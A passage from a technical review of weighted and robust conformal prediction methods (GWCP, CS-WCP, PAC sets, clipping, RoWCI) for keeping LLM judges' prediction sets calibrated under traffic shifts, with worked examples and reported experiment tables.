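The losses for τ and κ are also worst cases. If coverage is 97% on easy code and 85% on hard code, the change in difficulty above lowers overall coverage by only 0.7 points, while the theorem allows a drop of up to 6. But a developer can't put an upper bound on τ or κ from unlabeled traffic alone. Labeled deployment items can at least show that their sum is above zero.

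Without any limit on κ, useful sets are impossible. Shihab and Afrin show this with two cases in which the developer sees the same data. Every deployment answer is correct in one case and incorrect in the other. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both must include each label at least 90% of the time, so its sets contain an average of at least 1.8 of the two labels.

### One traffic sample or the average over many

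Estimating the deployment shares from m records lowers GWCP's guaranteed coverage by only 1/(m + 1). In the running example, Bhattacharyya and Barber's guarantee is 88.6%, compared with 85% for CS-WCP at the same α of 0.10, even though CS-WCP uses the higher threshold. The average guarantee is therefore not a reason to use the intervals.

But GWCP's guarantee averages over all the traffic samples a developer might have drawn. The developer draws only one and may use it for weeks, so any error in it affects every answer judged in that time. Suppose that 60 of the 120 deployment records are adversarial questions, instead of the expected 72, and that the other two groups have 30 each. The probability of a count this low is less than 2%. GWCP would then choose a lower threshold, perhaps one that misses 7 short questions, 5 code items and 16 adversarial questions. Coverage would be 90.2% at the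 estimated shares but 88.9% at the true ones.

CS-WCP protects against such samples. Its proof gives a stronger result than the theorem's formula. For any pair of counting samples whose intervals contain the true shares, coverage is at least 1 − α − τ − κ. With δ at 0.05, at least 95% of pairs meet this condition. If only the shares have changed, coverage for such a pair is at least 90%, averaged over calibration sets and new items.

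In the running example, this protection adds little. At the GWCP threshold, coverage is 98%, 95% and 86% in the three groups. These figures are fairly close, so errors in the estimated shares have a limited effect. With 120 deployment records, coverage varies between traffic samples with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With 10,000 records, this would fall to 0.05 points without any intervals. Coverage varies more between calibration sets, by about 1.9 points, and CS-WCP's guarantee still averages over those sets.

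The protection helps more when a judge's coverage is very low in one group. If coverage is 100% for 80% of the traffic and 50% for the rest, estimating the shares from 120 records gives overall coverage a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Even then, counting more records is usually easier.

### What the source intervals cost

CS-WCP computes intervals for the source shares as well as the deployment shares, although GWCP manages without the source shares.

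One could therefore keep only the deployment intervals and replace the source shares with the calibration set's own proportions, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the worked case, the limits would be 0.19 instead of 0.16 for short question answering, 0.57 instead of 0.36 for code, and 3.6 instead of 6.3 for adversarial factuality. The sum would be −1.5, so the rule would drop the label, which stays in the set only because of the source intervals.

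This variant would still protect the developer against an unlucky traffic sample. If the deployment intervals contain the true shares, the variant's sets include everything that GWCP would keep with those shares. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus the largest q/n, and the largest q/n is 0.6 points in the running example. The developer would also need only three intervals instead of six, so each could be narrower.

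The limits also allow mixes of traffic that the intervals rule out. With ratios of 0.16, 0.36 and 6.3, adversarial questions receive 88% of the total weight, although the interval for their deployment share only goes up to 72%. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 would exclude such combinations, but the developer could no longer choose each group's ratio separately.

### What happens when the intervals are wide

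As the intervals widen, L approaches zero and U grows without limit. A single group with a positive h is then enough to keep a label. In a group other than the new item's own, h is positive when more than a share α of the calibration scores are at least as large as the label's. A group with its own threshold would keep the label under almost the same condition. CS-WCP therefore ends up applying the highest group threshold to every item.

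With only 120 records, this nearly happens in the running example. The adversarial group's own threshold is the 91st smallest of its 100 scores, and CS-WCP's threshold is the 90th. CS-WCP also applies its threshold to short questions, where it covers 98.7% of the calibration items. A separate threshold for short questions would cover 90.3% of them and give more users a clear verdict.

Applying the most demanding threshold to every item is sensible when the developer can't tell which group an item belongs to. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a rule of this kind called max-p, which computes a p-value from each source of data and keeps a label if the largest one is high enough. Its sets reach the nominal coverage level whichever source an item comes from, and therefore on any mixture of sources, as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution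 Shift* (2025) also notes. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* also proposes learning scores that suit max-p, to make its sets smaller.

CS-WCP, however, requires the new item's group, because it adds 1 to each of that group's counts. A developer who knows the group can use separate thresholds instead, unless the groups have very few labels. CS-WCP's intervals can also be very wide then. With 20 groups and 120 records in each sample, a group with 6 records in both could have a share ratio from about 0.06 to 17. With 10,000 records in each sample and the same shares, the range would be 0.75 to 1.3. CS-WCP is therefore most useful to a developer who has many groups, few labels and thousands of records to count.

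### Limits on the weights of individual items

CS-WCP uses the same ratio for all items in a group. An earlier method by Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, allows a different ratio for each item. They wanted to predict how a patient would respond to a treatment when doctors might have had unrecorded reasons for choosing who received it. Their method assigns the ratio's lower limit to every calibration item that the threshold covers, and its upper limit to the new item and every calibration item that the threshold misses.

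With the limits from the running example, this rule would give short questions a weight of 0.66 if the threshold misses them and 0.16 if it covers them. The label in the worked case would then have a p-value of 29%, compared with 10.8% under CS-WCP, so the sets would be much larger. However, Jin and colleagues' guarantee also allows changes within groups. Hard code problems could become more common than easy ones, or incorrect answers more common than correct ones, as long as every item's ratio stays within its limits. In CS-WCP's theorem, the same changes would increase τ or κ.

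### PAC prediction sets

Neither GWCP nor CS-WCP protects against an unlucky calibration set. PAC prediction sets do. The name stands for "probably approximately correct": with a chosen probability over the data, the long-run share of misses is at most α. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, extend them to changed traffic in three steps:

1. Divide each calibration item's weight by the largest possible weight, and keep the item with that probability. The items that remain are a random sample of deployment traffic.
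2. For a candidate threshold, count the misses among these items and compute an upper confidence limit for the true miss rate.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which this limit is at most α.

If the developer knows only a range for each weight, the method uses the upper end for items the threshold misses and the lower end for items it covers, as Jin and colleagues do.

In the running example, the first step would keep about 167 of the 500 calibration items on average if it used the true weights. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 10%, the developer could allow no more than 10 misses among these 167, or 6%. If the largest weight might be 6.3 instead of 3, the first step would keep only about 79 items.

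Park and colleagues tested their method on images from 345 classes, with a 10% limit on misses and 50,000 calibration items. When the deployment images were all sketches, WCP with estimated weights missed 11.6% of the labels, and its sets contained 18.6 labels on average. The PAC method missed 7.8%, but its sets averaged 40.3 labels. Part of the increase in set size comes from the PAC method's strict guarantee, which allowed a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000.

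*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* applies the same approach when the shares of the labels change but the items with each label stay the same. To allow for error in the confusion-matrix correction, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for every entry of the matrix and every predicted share. It then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, finding the smallest and largest possible values at each step. It uses the resulting limits on the ratios in Park and colleagues' threshold calculation.

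These intervals would also suit a developer whose group tags come from an imperfect classifier, since CS-WCP treats every tag as correct. However, three groups would require twelve intervals, nine for the matrix and three for the predicted shares, while CS-WCP uses six.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* reports an experiment on health records in which the share of one label rose from 6% in the source data to 36.4% in deployment. A version of the method that treated the estimated weights as exact violated the PAC guarantee, while the version that used intervals for the weights satisfied it. For a small shift on an image dataset, though, the sets from the interval version were about as large as those from a crude method that assumes the largest weight for every item. The paper's five datasets had between 26,000 and 67,200 labeled calibration items, far more than the 150 in Shihab and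 Afrin's main question-answering experiments.

The methods differ mainly in what their guarantees average over:

| Method | Guaranteed coverage in the running example | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| GWCP | 88.6% | traffic samples, calibration sets and new items |
| CS-WCP | 90% for at least 95% of traffic samples | calibration sets and new items |
| Separate thresholds | 90%, with no traffic sample needed | calibration sets and new items |
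| PAC sets | 90% for at least 95% of all samples drawn | new items only |

*Guarantees at α = 0.10 when only the group shares change. CS-WCP and the PAC sets have a total error probability of 0.05.*

### Guarding against every distribution within a distance

The remaining approach requires no groups. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) build sets that reach the nominal level for every distribution within a chosen distance of the source. They measure distance with an f-divergence, which averages a penalty for how far the probability ratios are from 1. They show that the worst-case threshold is a higher quantile of the source scores. The level of that quantile depends on α and the distance, but not on the scores.

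One common choice takes half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. For the shift in the running example, the distance is

½ × (0.6 × (1/3 − 1)² + 0.2 × (1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (3 − 1)²) = 0.53

To keep 90% coverage for every distribution at this distance, the developer has to use the 99.2% quantile of the source scores. This threshold misses only about 4 of the 500 calibration items, whereas CS-WCP's misses 18 and GWCP's 25. The threshold is so high because it also protects against distributions in which all the extra traffic goes to the highest-scoring items, whatever their group. The same shift measured by total variation is 0.4, which exceeds the tolerated miss rate of 0.10, so every set would have to be full.

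The developer also has to choose the distance before seeing any deployment labels. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible distance from the source data, but they call their approach heuristic. If a judge's traffic changes mostly between known groups, the developer has little reason to protect against all other changes.

Ai and Ren (2024) argue in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that treating all changes alike can make sets too large. A developer can use unlabeled traffic to estimate the change in the items, but not the change in the labels of given items. Their method uses WCP weights for the first change and a worst-case distance only for the second. The method becomes ordinary WCP if the distance is zero, and the method of Cauchois and colleagues if the items haven't changed.

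If the label probabilities for any given item may change by up to 0.03 in total variation, the developer adjusts by using the 93% quantile of the weighted scores instead of the 90% quantile. In the running example, this gives almost the same threshold as CS-WCP with 120 records. A developer who counts enough traffic to know the shares well could therefore protect against a three-point change in the label probabilities instead of against counting error, with sets of about the same size.

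Ai and Ren's method allows for label changes in advance, whereas CS-WCP's theorem subtracts κ from the guarantee. A developer using CS-WCP can also allow for them in advance by lowering α from 0.10 to 0.07. Coverage is then at least 90% for any traffic sample whose intervals contain the true shares, provided that κ is at most 0.03 and the items within each group haven't changed.

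## Weighting when group membership is not observed

Separate thresholds and CS-WCP require the group of each new item, and GWCP requires each group's share of deployment traffic. Some developers have neither. For example, a chatbot may log only the text of the requests it receives, and a company that judges answers from a partner may not know which model wrote them. The developer can use a classifier to guess the groups or, without using groups, give more weight to calibration items that resemble deployment traffic.

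### Predicting the group

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the developer knows the groups of the calibration items but not those of the deployment items. They train a classifier that gives each new item a probability of belonging to each group, and use these probabilities in place of the deployment shares:

1. For a candidate threshold, count each group's calibration scores at or below it, and divide by n + 1, where n is the group's number of calibration items.
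2. Average these fractions over the groups, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the average reaches 1 − α.

GWCP does almost the same but divides by n. Wang and colleagues propose two versions. The per-item version uses each item's own probabilities, so thresholds differ between items. The batch version averages the probabilities over many deployment items and sets one threshold for all of them.

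The coverage proofs require the classifier to be right on average. The per-item version requires multicalibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the items given a 0.7 probability of being code must be code in every mix of traffic the developer might face. The batch version requires only multiaccuracy, which means that the average probability for a group must equal the group's true share in every such mix, so errors on individual items can cancel out.

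Multiaccuracy is very demanding if it has to hold for every possible mix, although Wang and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy. If the mix is all code, the average probability that the classifier assigns to code must be 1, so it has to be certain about every code item. The same is true for the other groups, so only a perfect classifier meets the requirement.

An imperfect classifier's average probability can be far from the true share of adversarial questions. The classifier in the earlier example recognizes 70% of adversarial questions and wrongly tags 5% of other items. If its probabilities are accurate for source traffic with 20% adversarial questions, they are 0.78 for items it tags as adversarial and 0.07 for the rest. When the true share rises to 0.60, the average probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.38. The Rogan–Gladen correction also works here. The developer replaces r and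 f with the average probabilities for known adversarial items (0.57) and other items (0.11), and the corrected estimate is 0.60.

The per-item version can fail even with the best possible classifier. Suppose deployment traffic is half short questions and half adversarial ones, and that 70% of the short questions look the same to any classifier as 30% of the adversarial ones. The best classifier gives each of these look-alikes a 0.3 probability of being adversarial. Suppose also that only the adversarial look-alikes have high nonconformity scores. The mixture for a look-alike gives adversarial scores a weight of 0.3, and 30% of those scores are high, so high scores make up 9% of the mixture. This is below the 10% allowed, so the threshold stays low and the prediction sets fail to cover any of the adversarial look-alikes. These are 15% of the traffic, so coverage is 85%.

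The proof does not account for this because it assumes a new item is exchangeable with its whole group, even after the classifier has marked it as a look-alike. The batch version avoids the problem by using one threshold for all items. High scores make up 15% of its mixture, so the threshold has to rise.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs from 26 groups, using 100 random mixes and a 90% target. With a vision transformer and a simple probability score, coverage without weights had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across the mixes. The per-item version reduced this to 0.9 points and the batch version to 0.6, as low as with the true group shares. Average coverage for the batch version was 91.2%. It exceeded 90% because of the division by n + 1. With 75 calibration images per group, the threshold has to cover 0.9 × 76/75 = 91.2% of them.

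### Using only text similarity

Wang and colleagues also propose a version for developers who don't know the groups of the calibration items either. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new item, it keeps only the most similar calibration items, such as the top 10%, and takes a quantile of their scores, weighting the closest items most. Wang and colleagues do not prove a coverage guarantee for this version.

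They tested it on detecting hallucinations, meaning false answers, from LLaMA-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4o labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The method used only false answers for calibration because the aim was to flag a chosen share of them, called the recall. The full calibration pool had 819 questions from each dataset, and the test pool had 500 from each.

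Average recall was close to the target with and without the similarity weights, but across 100 mixes of the two datasets, recall varied less with the weights for all three uncertainty scores that Wang and colleagues tried. This was an easy case for text similarity because trivia questions and math problems look so different. The nearest calibration items probably all come from the same dataset as the new item, so the method works much like setting a separate threshold for each dataset. Two models' answers to the same questions would be harder to separate.

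### Weights from a source-or-deployment classifier

Another approach estimates the WCP weights directly. The developer trains a classifier to tell source items from deployment items. If it gives an item a probability c of coming from deployment, the item's weight is

w = c / (1 − c) × (number of source items / number of deployment items)

If the samples are the same size, an item with c = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. The classifier doesn't require correctness labels or group labels.

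*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to embeddings of the prompts. It also replaces the new item's weight in the WCP formula with the largest weight of any calibration item. An unusual prompt then no longer gets a full set just because its own weight is very large, and the whole batch of deployment prompts can share one threshold.

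The method was tested on six-option multiple-choice questions based on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. Each test used one of 17 subjects for calibration and another for evaluation, giving 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open models. The target coverage was 90%. Without weights, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short of the target. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made low coverage less common, but it modestly increased set size.

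It is less clear that the weights worked by finding the right calibration items. The largest weight also acts as a safety margin, because the method assigns it to an infinitely high score. Lin and colleagues prove that this margin depends on the effective sample size (the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares). With an effective size of 400, the margin is between 0.25% and 4.8% of the total weight. At 4.8%, the threshold rises from the 90% quantile of the weighted scores to the 94.5% quantile, even if the weights are meaningless.

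Lin and colleagues argue that their method does more than enlarge all sets, because coverage rose most for the pairs where it had been lowest. But a higher threshold alone could produce this pattern, since pairs with many misses have more to gain. A comparison with unweighted sets of the same average size would distinguish between the two explanations.

Their theory allows any weights, but subtracts a penalty from the coverage guarantee. The penalty is small if the heavily weighted calibration items have score distributions similar to the new item's. A developer can't check this similarity without labeled deployment items.

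### When the weights change nothing

Text-based weights can fail when two tasks have almost no text in common. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a companion study to their CS-WCP paper, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this with judges' stated probabilities. They fitted an S-shaped curve to labeled source items (Platt scaling) and used it to adjust the probabilities on another task. In a second version, they weighted the source items by how similar the words in their questions were to those in the new task.

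Across 448 transfers between tasks, the mean squared error of the adjusted probabilities was 0.362 both with and without the weights. The median classifier separated source from deployment questions perfectly. If every source item looks equally unlike the new task, all the weights are about equally small. Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights and rescaled all of them to average 1, which left them nearly identical, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24.

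To check their code, they constructed data where the source and deployment samples overlapped and weighting should help. On this data, the estimated weights reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, and the true weights reduced it to 0.257. They therefore attribute the failure on real tasks to the lack of overlap in the words of the questions, but make no claim about other ways of representing the text.

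However, each classifier had only 24 source and 16 deployment questions, and Afrin and Shihab did not set aside data for computing the weights. With so many different words and so few questions, a classifier can often separate its own training examples perfectly even if they come from the same task. The perfect separation is therefore weaker evidence for a lack of overlap than it seems, although math problems and programming tasks clearly differ in wording.

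Weights based on text can help if the calibration and test samples are more alike. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) divided a set of medical questions into easier ones for calibration and harder ones for testing. Resampling the calibration questions by estimated weights moved coverage closer to the target in groups where it had been too high or too low. Both samples came from the same dataset, so they probably overlapped more than two separate tasks would.

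### A high effective sample size can mislead

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread across the calibration items. It is n if all n weights are equal and close to 1 if one item has nearly all the weight. A low value is a reliable sign that the threshold depends on a few items, but a high value doesn't mean that the calibration items resemble deployment traffic. For example, 500 equally weighted short questions have an effective sample size of 500 even if all deployment traffic is code.

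Landesberg and Narayan (2025) faced this problem with response policies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They had a log of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 user prompts and wanted to estimate the average quality of other policies' answers. They weighted each logged answer by the probability that the new policy would write it, divided by the probability that the old policy would.

| New policy | Effective size, raw weights | Effective size, smoothed weights | Logged answers typical of the new policy |
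|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful answers | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

*Effective sample size as a share of the logged answers, from Landesberg and Narayan. "Typical" means in a range that contains 90% of the new policy's own answers.*

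Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to more than 80% for the three changed policies. But the estimates made with the smoothed weights put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothing made the weights more even but didn't add answers like those of the new policies.

The raw weights were also inaccurate. When only the random seed changed, every weight should have been 1, giving an effective size of 100%, but the effective size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan got much better results by generating new answers with each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge, which ranked about 94% of pairs correctly. They were estimating averages, but for prediction sets too, weighting the old model's answers cannot reveal the judge's errors on a kind of answer that the old model never wrote.

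### Weighting on features that explain judge errors

Most of a text's content has little to do with whether the judge makes a mistake on it. A classifier may separate two tasks by their vocabulary even if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, call this information overload. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), reduces each judged item to a few features that explain the judge's errors, then computes the weights from those features alone. They report that its coverage was closer to the nominal level than that of the other calibration methods they tested when the model, response policy or topic changed.

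Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, use RoWCI to train a language model on answers without known labels, and they give its formulas. In their main experiments, a judge looks at eight answers to the same question and gives each answer five features:

- whether the judge can verify the answer
- whether the reasoning supports it
- whether it meets the stated requirements
- how many of the other answers agree with it
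- whether it has more support than any alternative answer

Each feature is 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 243 combinations. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the true label, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, from the features. Call its prediction s.
2. On separate calibration items, compute the nonconformity score |true label − s|.
3. Train a classifier to tell source from deployment items by their features, and compute the weights with the formula above.
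4. Take the weighted 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores as the cutoff t, including the new item's weight as WCP does.
5. Return the interval from s − t to s + t, cut off at 0 and 1.

If s is 0.8 and t is 0.6, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1. It contains 1 but not 0, so the prediction set holds only the label "correct".

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues divide each score by a scale factor, which is twice the distance from s to the nearer of 0 and 1, or 0.05 if that is larger. They then multiply the cutoff for a new item by that item's scale factor. A wrong answer with s = 0.6 has a scaled score of 0.75, and one with s = 0.95 has a scaled score of 9.5, so confident mistakes raise the cutoff much more than less confident ones.

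Source and deployment traffic are much more likely to overlap on so few feature combinations than on their full text. But the method assumes that items with the same features are equally likely to be correct in both. If the judge mistakenly verifies a new model's wrong code more often than the old model's, fewer answers with the same features will be correct, and the weights can't fix this. The two agreement features also require several answers to the same question, which a chatbot doesn't normally produce.

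The coverage figures in *Range-GRPO* come from a synthetic task in which a small model learned to pick one of ten words, and properties of the words replaced the judge's features. As the model changed during training, average coverage was 93.1% at a nominal level of 90%. All the methods in that comparison used weighted intervals, so the result does not show how much the weights helped.

### Clipping extreme weights

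Afrin and Shihab cap their weights at the 95th percentile, as do Lee and colleagues, so that a few items can't determine the threshold. This clipping makes the threshold more stable but gives too little weight to the items most typical of deployment traffic. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) estimate the resulting bias and raise the coverage target to offset it. Shihab and Afrin list clipped WCP among the methods closest to CS-WCP.

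The bias is the average amount, over source traffic, by which the true weights exceed the cap. Because true weights average 1, this is also 1 minus the average clipped weight. In the running example, the true weights are 1/3 for short questions, 1 for code and 3 for adversarial questions, with source shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Cap | Average clipped weight | Bias | Raised target |
|---|---|---|---|
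| 3 or more | 1.00 | 0 | 90% |
| 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 94% |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | above 100% |

The bias is the share of deployment traffic that the clipped weights leave out. In the worst case, the threshold covers none of that traffic, so the coverage target has to rise by about the same share. GWCP treats groups without calibration items in nearly the same way. If those groups make up 5% of traffic and the target is 90%, GWCP uses the 94.7% quantile, while Wang and Goel's rule would use 95%. If the bias reaches α, every item gets a full set.

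In practice, the developer doesn't know the true weights. Wang and Goel choose a weight function that minimizes half the average squared weight over source items, minus the average weight over deployment items. Without a cap, the true weights minimize this quantity. For a group, the minimizing weight is q/p. Wang and Goel apply the cap during the fit instead of afterward because very large weights make the fit unstable. They then average the fitted weights over a sample of source items, subtract the result from 1 to estimate the bias, and add a small margin for estimation error. The guarantee can still fall short if the true weights don't have the form the developer assumed.

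A low average weight can also reveal a mismatch between source and deployment traffic that the effective sample size misses. If the two do not overlap, accurate weights are close to 0 for every source item. The effective sample size can still be high, but the estimated bias is close to 1 and every item gets a full prediction set. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1, as Afrin and Shihab do, removes this warning.

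Choosing the cap is difficult because a low cap causes more bias and larger sets, while a high cap brings back the instability. Wang and Goel recommend a criterion that penalizes higher caps, because cross-validation can select very different caps on different splits.

The experiment used wildlife photographs from 20 camera locations as source data and from 20 others as deployment data, with a coverage target of 80% and 30 trials. Split conformal prediction fell clearly short of the target. WCP came close on average with and without clipping, but its coverage varied less between trials with clipping. With caps of 40 and 80, coverage dropped well below 80%. The 80% target also left more room for correction than a judge's developer would have at 90%, where clipping can leave out less than a tenth of deployment traffic before every prediction set becomes full.

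## What the experiments on LLM judges show

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far on photographs, health records or simulated data. Shihab and Afrin tested several of them on LLM judges, first with controlled changes in the mix of traffic and then with moves from one task to another. At the same nominal level, CS-WCP had higher coverage than the other methods. But its sets were the largest, and plain split conformal prediction gives similar or better results when α is low enough to make its sets as large as those of CS-WCP.

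### Judges, tasks and sample sizes

The eight judges are open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters: TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, MiniCPM-2B, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, StableLM-Zephyr-3B, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini, Zephyr-7B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct also wrote some of the answers, so it judged some of its own answers. The only labels are correct and incorrect.

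The experiments have three parts:

- **336 constructed shifts.** In 288 of them, the judges score answers to questions from six datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), BoolQ and StrategyQA (yes/no questions), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The groups are the three models that wrote the answers. In the other 48, the judges score dialogue summaries from the SAMSum collection, and the groups are the three ways of constructing a summary.
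- **336 transfers between tasks.** Shihab and Afrin calibrate each judge on one of these seven tasks and test it on another, which gives 42 ordered pairs per judge. The groups are three text clusters.
- **48 code transfers.** The judges score programs written for HumanEval, a set of coding problems with unit tests, and the mix of answer-producing models changes. Shihab and Afrin report these separately because fewer items were available.

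Each summary transfer has only 50 calibration and 50 test items, a third as many as each question-answering transfer.

The transfers are not independent. Each answer-producing model supplied 480 answers per question-answering dataset, or 1,440 in total, but each of the six moves between mixes needs 750 for every judge, so the same answers appear in several transfers. Both sets of 336 transfers also come from only 56 combinations of judge and task. Afrin and Shihab warn about the same problem in their companion study, where 448 transfers come from 64 such combinations.

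### Coverage, set size and failures

Shihab and Afrin call a transfer a point failure if its measured coverage is below 0.90. They also count the transfers they can certify, meaning that the test results are good enough to conclude that true coverage is at least 0.85, even after adjusting for testing many transfers at once.

| Method (α = 0.10) | Constructed: coverage | Size | Failures | Between tasks: coverage | Size | Failures |
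|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| WCP, exact share ratios | 96.4% | 1.70 | 27 | – | – | – |
| WCP, classifier weights | 95.7% | 1.66 | 38 | 90.0% | 1.65 | 112 |
| Group plug-in | 96.4% | 1.70 | 28 | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
| CS-WCP | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |

*Mean coverage, mean set size (out of two labels) and point failures out of 336, from Shihab and Afrin. Exact ratios are known only for the constructed shifts.*

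Two other ways of estimating weights from the text had 41 and 42 failures on the constructed shifts, hardly fewer than plain conformal prediction.

The number of certified transfers rose from 202 with plain conformal prediction to 244 with CS-WCP on the constructed shifts, and from 181 to 276 between tasks. Certification requires measured coverage well above the floor of 0.85. If the adjustment splits a total error of 5% equally over 336 transfers, a question-answering transfer can have at most 7 misses in 150 test items, or 95.3% coverage. Under the same split, a summary transfer can't be certified even with no misses, because 50 test items are too few. The published counts fit this calculation, since no method certified more than 287 transfers on the constructed shifts, and 288 of the transfers are question-answering.

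### Most failures on constructed shifts are noise

Plain conformal prediction averaged 95.4% coverage on the constructed shifts, above the 90% target, even though the mix of traffic changed in every one. This is partly because the experiments include each shift and its reverse, so gains and losses from the change in shares largely cancel in the average. But cancellation alone would leave coverage near 90%, so something else must have added about five points, probably tied scores. In the companion study, the same eight judges state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and Afrin and Shihab describe these numbers as coarse.

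A failure count is hard to interpret without the count expected from a correct procedure. With no ties and no change in traffic, sampling noise alone would put measured coverage below 90% in about 42% of the question-answering transfers and 37% of the summary transfers. That is about 140 failures out of 336, compared with 44 for plain conformal prediction after the traffic changed. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on how far average coverage is above the target.

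Weighted conformal prediction (WCP) still had 27 failures when given the exact share ratios. Shihab and Afrin built the data so that only the shares changed, so WCP's guarantee applies and these failures come from unlucky calibration or test samples. Plain conformal prediction had 44 failures, but its sets were smaller. Lowering α raised its mean set size to 1.74 and cut its failures to 16. Interpolating between these two settings gives about 28 failures at WCP's mean set size of 1.70. Knowing the exact shares therefore gave no visible advantage over using larger sets.

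CS-WCP's 13 failures reflect the same effect. CS-WCP keeps extra labels to allow for counting error, and these also happen to protect against unlucky calibration samples.

The constructed shifts may be too mild to lower coverage much. Each one moves 40% of the traffic from one group to another. By the coverage identity, plain coverage could fall from 95.4% to below 90% only if the two groups differed in coverage by more than 13 points. For question answering, the groups are three small models whose answers may be about equally hard to judge. Replacing one model entirely with another would move all the traffic, so a gap of six points would be enough, but Shihab and Afrin did not test this.

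The summary experiments should be harder, because how a summary was constructed determines its label. But their results are averaged with those of the other experiments, so it isn't clear whether they failed more often.

### Failures between tasks are real

On transfers between tasks, plain conformal prediction averaged 88.2% coverage, slightly below the target, but coverage varied widely from one transfer to another. By the calculation above, a certified transfer between tasks needs measured coverage of at least 95.7%. Plain conformal prediction had 181 certified transfers, 128 failures, and 27 in between. For the average to be 88.2%, the failed transfers must have averaged between 70% and 77% coverage.

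Sampling noise can't explain such low figures. With 120 calibration items and 140 test items, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points when traffic is unchanged, so 75% would be about four standard deviations below the target. A developer who moved one of these judges to a new task had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting prediction sets that missed about a quarter of the true labels.

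CS-WCP reduced the failures to 48 and raised average coverage to 96.2%. The remaining failures are consistent with its theorem, which allows lower coverage when the items or labels within a cluster change.

The code transfers follow the same pattern. Plain conformal prediction had 7 failures out of 48 and 24 certified transfers, while CS-WCP had no failures and 29 certified transfers. But all the mean set sizes were between 1.89 and 1.94, so about nine in ten answers got both labels. If no sets are empty, a mean size of 1.94 means that only 6% of answers get a single label, so a method can miss at most 6% of labels even if all those single labels are wrong.

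### Comparing methods at equal set size

Any method can raise its coverage by returning larger sets, so Shihab and Afrin also ran plain conformal prediction and group plug-in at lower values of α:

| Method | α | Constructed shifts | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 0.075 | 97.1% / 1.74 / 16 | 89.8% / 1.65 / 110 |
| Plain conformal prediction | 0.05 | 98.2% / 1.81 / 3 | 92.7% / 1.74 / 80 |
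| Plain conformal prediction | 0.02 | 99.1% / 1.86 / 1 | 97.1% / 1.88 / 31 |
| Group plug-in | 0.075 | 97.5% / 1.76 / 8 | 97.0% / 1.89 / 38 |
| Group plug-in | 0.05 | 98.6% / 1.83 / 1 | 97.9% / 1.92 / 27 |
| CS-WCP | 0.10 | 97.3% / 1.74 / 13 | 96.2% / 1.87 / 48 |

*Mean coverage, mean set size and point failures, from Shihab and Afrin.*

On the constructed shifts, plain conformal prediction at α = 0.075 has the same mean set size as CS-WCP but fails 16 times, while CS-WCP fails 13 times. The transfers overlap so much that this difference is only weak evidence that CS-WCP is more reliable.

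For shifts between tasks, plain conformal prediction does better than CS-WCP. At α = 0.02, it has a mean set size of 1.88, coverage of 97.1% and 31 failures, while CS-WCP has a mean set size of 1.87, coverage of 96.2% and 48 failures. Group plug-in performs about as well as CS-WCP. Interpolating between its results at α = 0.10 and 0.075 gives 96.2% coverage and about 46 failures at a size of 1.87. Classifier weights don't help. At a size of 1.65, they give 90.0% coverage and 112 failures, compared with 89.8% and 110 for plain conformal prediction.

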